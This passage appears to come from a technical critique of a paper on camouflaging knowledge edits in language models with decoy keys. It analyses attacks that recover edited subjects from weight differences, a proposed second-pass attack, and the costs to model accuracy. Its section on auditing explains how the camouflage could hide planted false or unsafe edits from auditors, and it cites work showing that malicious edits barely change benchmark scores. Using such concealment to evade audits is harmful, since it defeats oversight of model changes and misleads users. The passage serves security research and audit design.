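At α = 1, the mean rank is close to 150.5, which is what it would be if the 100 decoys took the first 100 places and the true subjects took the next 100. An attacker who suspected camouflage could then find nearly all the true subjects by doubling the length of the list. This no longer works at α = 5, where the mean rank is 394. If all the decoys still rank first, about 244 (14%) of the other 1,800 names also outrank the average true subject. In a pool of ten million similar names, the same share would be more than a million, so strong camouflage might protect much better against an attacker with a long list than the mean rank suggests.

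The defence works less well on zsRE. With MEMIT, the mean rank reaches 162 at α = 3, where 88% of edits succeed. Raising α to 4 increases the mean rank only to 176 and lowers edit success to 59%.

For ROME, the decoy key is the average of ten subjects' keys. On CounterFact, the true subject's mean rank is 1.2 at α = 3, 12.6 at α = 5 and 17.2 at α = 9. On zsRE it reaches 30.4. Geometry explains the jump between α = 3 and α = 5. If all the keys were the same length and at right angles to each other, each of the ten subjects would overlap only partly with their average, and all ten would rank above the true subject once α exceeded √10, or about 3.2, putting it 11th. The defence adds little work for an attacker, who has to check 20 or 30 names instead of one.

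### What the camouflage costs

According to the abstract, the defence doesn't compromise editing utility. This is fair for the edits themselves up to α = 5 on CounterFact, but at that strength, correct answers about the decoys fall from 51% to 36% with MEMIT and from 52% to 22% with AlphaEdit. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If the edits remove private data, the decoys may well be other real people, and the developer would be protecting one person by making the model less accurate about another.

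Surprisingly, the decoys lose almost nothing at α = 1, where, by the formula, their outputs should shift about as much as those of the true subjects. Perhaps the shifts are too small to override the facts the model already stores about the decoys. Or Sun and colleagues may have camouflaged only the shallowest edited layer, where MEMIT makes a fraction of the total change. They describe the defence for a single matrix and don't appear to say whether they applied it to every edited layer. A developer would have to camouflage every edited layer, because otherwise an outsider could run the edited model to get the keys for the next layer and attack that layer's weight difference instead.

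The camouflage must also disturb ordinary text more than the original update, because MEMIT and ROME compute the update that disturbs it least for given shifts to the edited keys. For one edit and a decoy whose key doesn't overlap with the true key after weighting by C⁻¹, the camouflage multiplies the mean squared effect on ordinary keys by about 1 + α², which is 26 at α = 5. On six general benchmarks, Sun and colleagues found that the model kept most of its ability at α = 5 but lost more at higher strengths. ROME edits hardly affected the scores, presumably because a single edit disturbs so little.

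In theory the second constraint should keep every edit working at any α, yet AlphaEdit's success rate fell to 46% at α = 7. Sun and colleagues attribute this to an update that strays too far from the original least-squares solution, and to the many near-zero eigenvalues of P, which make the inverse unstable. The single-edit formula shows how such instability can arise, because it divides by k̃ᵀC⁻¹k, which can get close to zero if the decoy's key overlaps negatively with the true one. If that overlap is −0.15 times the true key's overlap with itself, the divisor shrinks to a quarter of its original size at α = 5 and a twentieth at α = 7. The update still gives the right output for the exact key the editor used, but the key in an actual prompt is slightly different, and dividing by such a small number magnifies the difference.

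### Searching the outputs instead

The decoys also interfere with the output-only search, which looks for names whose answers changed. For MEMIT on CounterFact, the search's recall fell from 0.66 without camouflage to 0.57 at α = 1, 0.42 at α = 3, 0.03 at α = 5 and zero at α = 7. The results on zsRE were similar.

However, camouflage hurts the weight-based attack more. At strengths of 1, 3 and 5, the true subjects' mean rank was 86, 153 and 324 in the output search and 149, 206 and 394 in the weight-based search. An outsider with both sets of weights would therefore do better to query the models than to analyse the weights, at least until the strength reaches 7.

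An outsider could also try all 1,000 templates on all 2,000 names instead of asking one generic question per name. This would take two million short queries to each model, which is feasible for someone running the models locally. The altered answers about decoys would cause false alarms, and Sun and colleagues don't report how many.

### What the theorems guarantee

Sun and colleagues prove two results about an outsider who doesn't know the residual matrix R. One of them, Theorem H.3, shows that any camouflaged update could also have come from an ordinary edit with K̃ as its key matrix and a suitable set of residuals. The outsider therefore can't tell from the weight difference alone whether the developer used camouflage.

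Theorem H.4 shows that for almost any matrix K′ of the same shape as the true key matrix K, some set of residuals would give exactly the same camouflaged update. The exceptions are a negligible share of matrices for which a required inverse doesn't exist. The update therefore reveals essentially nothing about K beyond what K̃ reveals.

Both theorems allow any vector to be a key. But the attacker in Sun and colleagues' threat model has the unedited model and a list of names, and so can compute the keys of real names, which weakens both guarantees. The columns of K̃ are mixtures, so they generally aren't the keys of any names. With weak camouflage, the attacker might notice that no name scores as close to 1 as it should.

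The outsider could use the same knowledge to remove the decoys. Each recovered direction is a combination of true keys and decoy keys. The decoys are easy to identify because they rank first, so the outsider can add their keys to the recovered space. The enlarged space contains every true key, since each one equals a column of K̃ minus a multiple of a decoy's key. The outsider then scores all the names again, and the true subjects should score close to 1.

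In the toy example, the recovered direction (1, 1, 4.24) and the decoy's key (0, 0, 1) span a plane that contains (1, 1, 0), so the edited key's score rises from 0.32 to 1. For 100 edits, the enlarged space has 200 dimensions. Sun and colleagues' attack worked well in a space of that size after two ordinary updates.

No published study seems to have tried this second pass, and it could fail if the outsider's keys for the decoys are inaccurate. Reconstructing a true key multiplies any error in the decoy's key by roughly α. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the attacker and the editor use the same generic template, so the errors would be zero. An editor could instead use a secret template, and the outsider would then have to rely on keys changing little between templates. The obvious next experiment would be to test the second pass with both matching and different templates, since the defence offers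 little protection if it works.

### Does finding R presuppose the secret?

An attacker who recovered R could get around both theorems, but Sun and colleagues argue that this would be circular, because computing R already requires the facts the defence protects.

This argument is reasonable for an attacker who starts with nothing, but checking a guess is much easier than finding the answer from scratch. Password databases have the same weakness. They store passwords in a scrambled form that is very hard to reverse, but an attacker can scramble a million likely passwords and look for matches.

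An outsider with a list of 500 complete facts (subject, relation, original object and target object) could run the editor's procedure on each one to get the key k and the residual r, then compare r with ΔW_def k. For a ROME edit, the two should match, because the second constraint preserves the shift for the true key. In a batch, the match would be looser because the residuals are mixed. The outsider's optimisation could also end at a different vector from the editor's, and nobody appears to have measured how much these vectors vary between runs.

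With complete facts, though, the outsider doesn't need R. They can ask both models each question and see whether the answer changed from the original object to the target. The camouflage can't prevent this because it keeps the edits working. If only the edited model is available, the classifiers that Youssef and colleagues trained to judge single facts might still work, though the decoys could cause more false alarms.

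A developer can therefore rely on the circularity argument only when outsiders don't know what to ask. That may be enough protection for deleted personal data, because someone who already suspects that the model memorised Alice's phone number can ask the old model directly. Someone who plants a claim that an auditor is likely to check is much less protected.

### Other ways to hide or recover a change

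Similar defences exist for machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples, usually by further training. *UnlearnShield* (2026) perturbs the model after unlearning so that the weight difference reveals less about the deleted data. It limits the size of the perturbation to preserve accuracy and adds a term to keep the data forgotten. *WARP* (2025) instead adds randomness using symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the model's outputs the same.

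A simple symmetry probably wouldn't hide the edits discussed here. For example, a developer could double one input to the edited matrix and halve the weights that receive it, but an outsider could measure the doubling in earlier weights, which the edit doesn't change, and undo it.

*Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) studies image-generating models that forget a concept when the developer sets some weights to zero. The zeros reveal which weights mattered, so the proposed defence replaces them with random values that resemble ordinary weights. Larger values hide the change better but damage the images if they are too large, a trade-off similar to the one with α.

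Hiding the subject also doesn't remove the old answer from the model. *The Tokens Remember* describes an attack that splits a question into unusual tokens without changing its text, which often keeps the edit from taking effect. The attack uses only the released model. On average, its top five guesses included the pre-edit answer for 74.5% of the modified facts. The attacker must already have a question to ask, so camouflage could make this attack harder only by hiding which questions are worth asking. The study didn't test the attack on camouflaged edits.

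### Privacy against auditing

Sun and colleagues want regulators to use their attack to audit model updates, and suggest making "edit auditability" a standard requirement. But their defence would help a developer evade such an audit. It uses the same formula whether the edit removes a phone number or inserts a false claim, and by Theorem H.3, an auditor who has only the weight difference couldn't enforce a ban on camouflage.

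Ordinary testing is a poor substitute. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that five edits inserting false, biased or unsafe content hardly changed two Llama chat models' scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. An auditor who looked only at such scores would miss the edits.

The conflict is less severe for the target objects, because the camouflage changes only the row space of the update and leaves its column space the same as that of R. This could suit both sides, because the target object is of little use to a data thief but could expose a planted claim. Testing EditScope, the decoder by Youssef and colleagues, on camouflaged edits would be worthwhile. The camouflaged update is also larger at high strengths, so it may be easier to remove by deleting the matrix's leading components.

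A developer could also disclose the edits and decoys to an auditor in confidence. The auditor could then rerun the editor on the declared facts, using the same random prefixes and optimisation settings, and compare the resulting update with the published weight difference. Recomputing the update from the developer's own keys and residuals wouldn't be enough, because Theorem H.4 shows that a dishonest developer could supply false ones that reproduce the update exactly.
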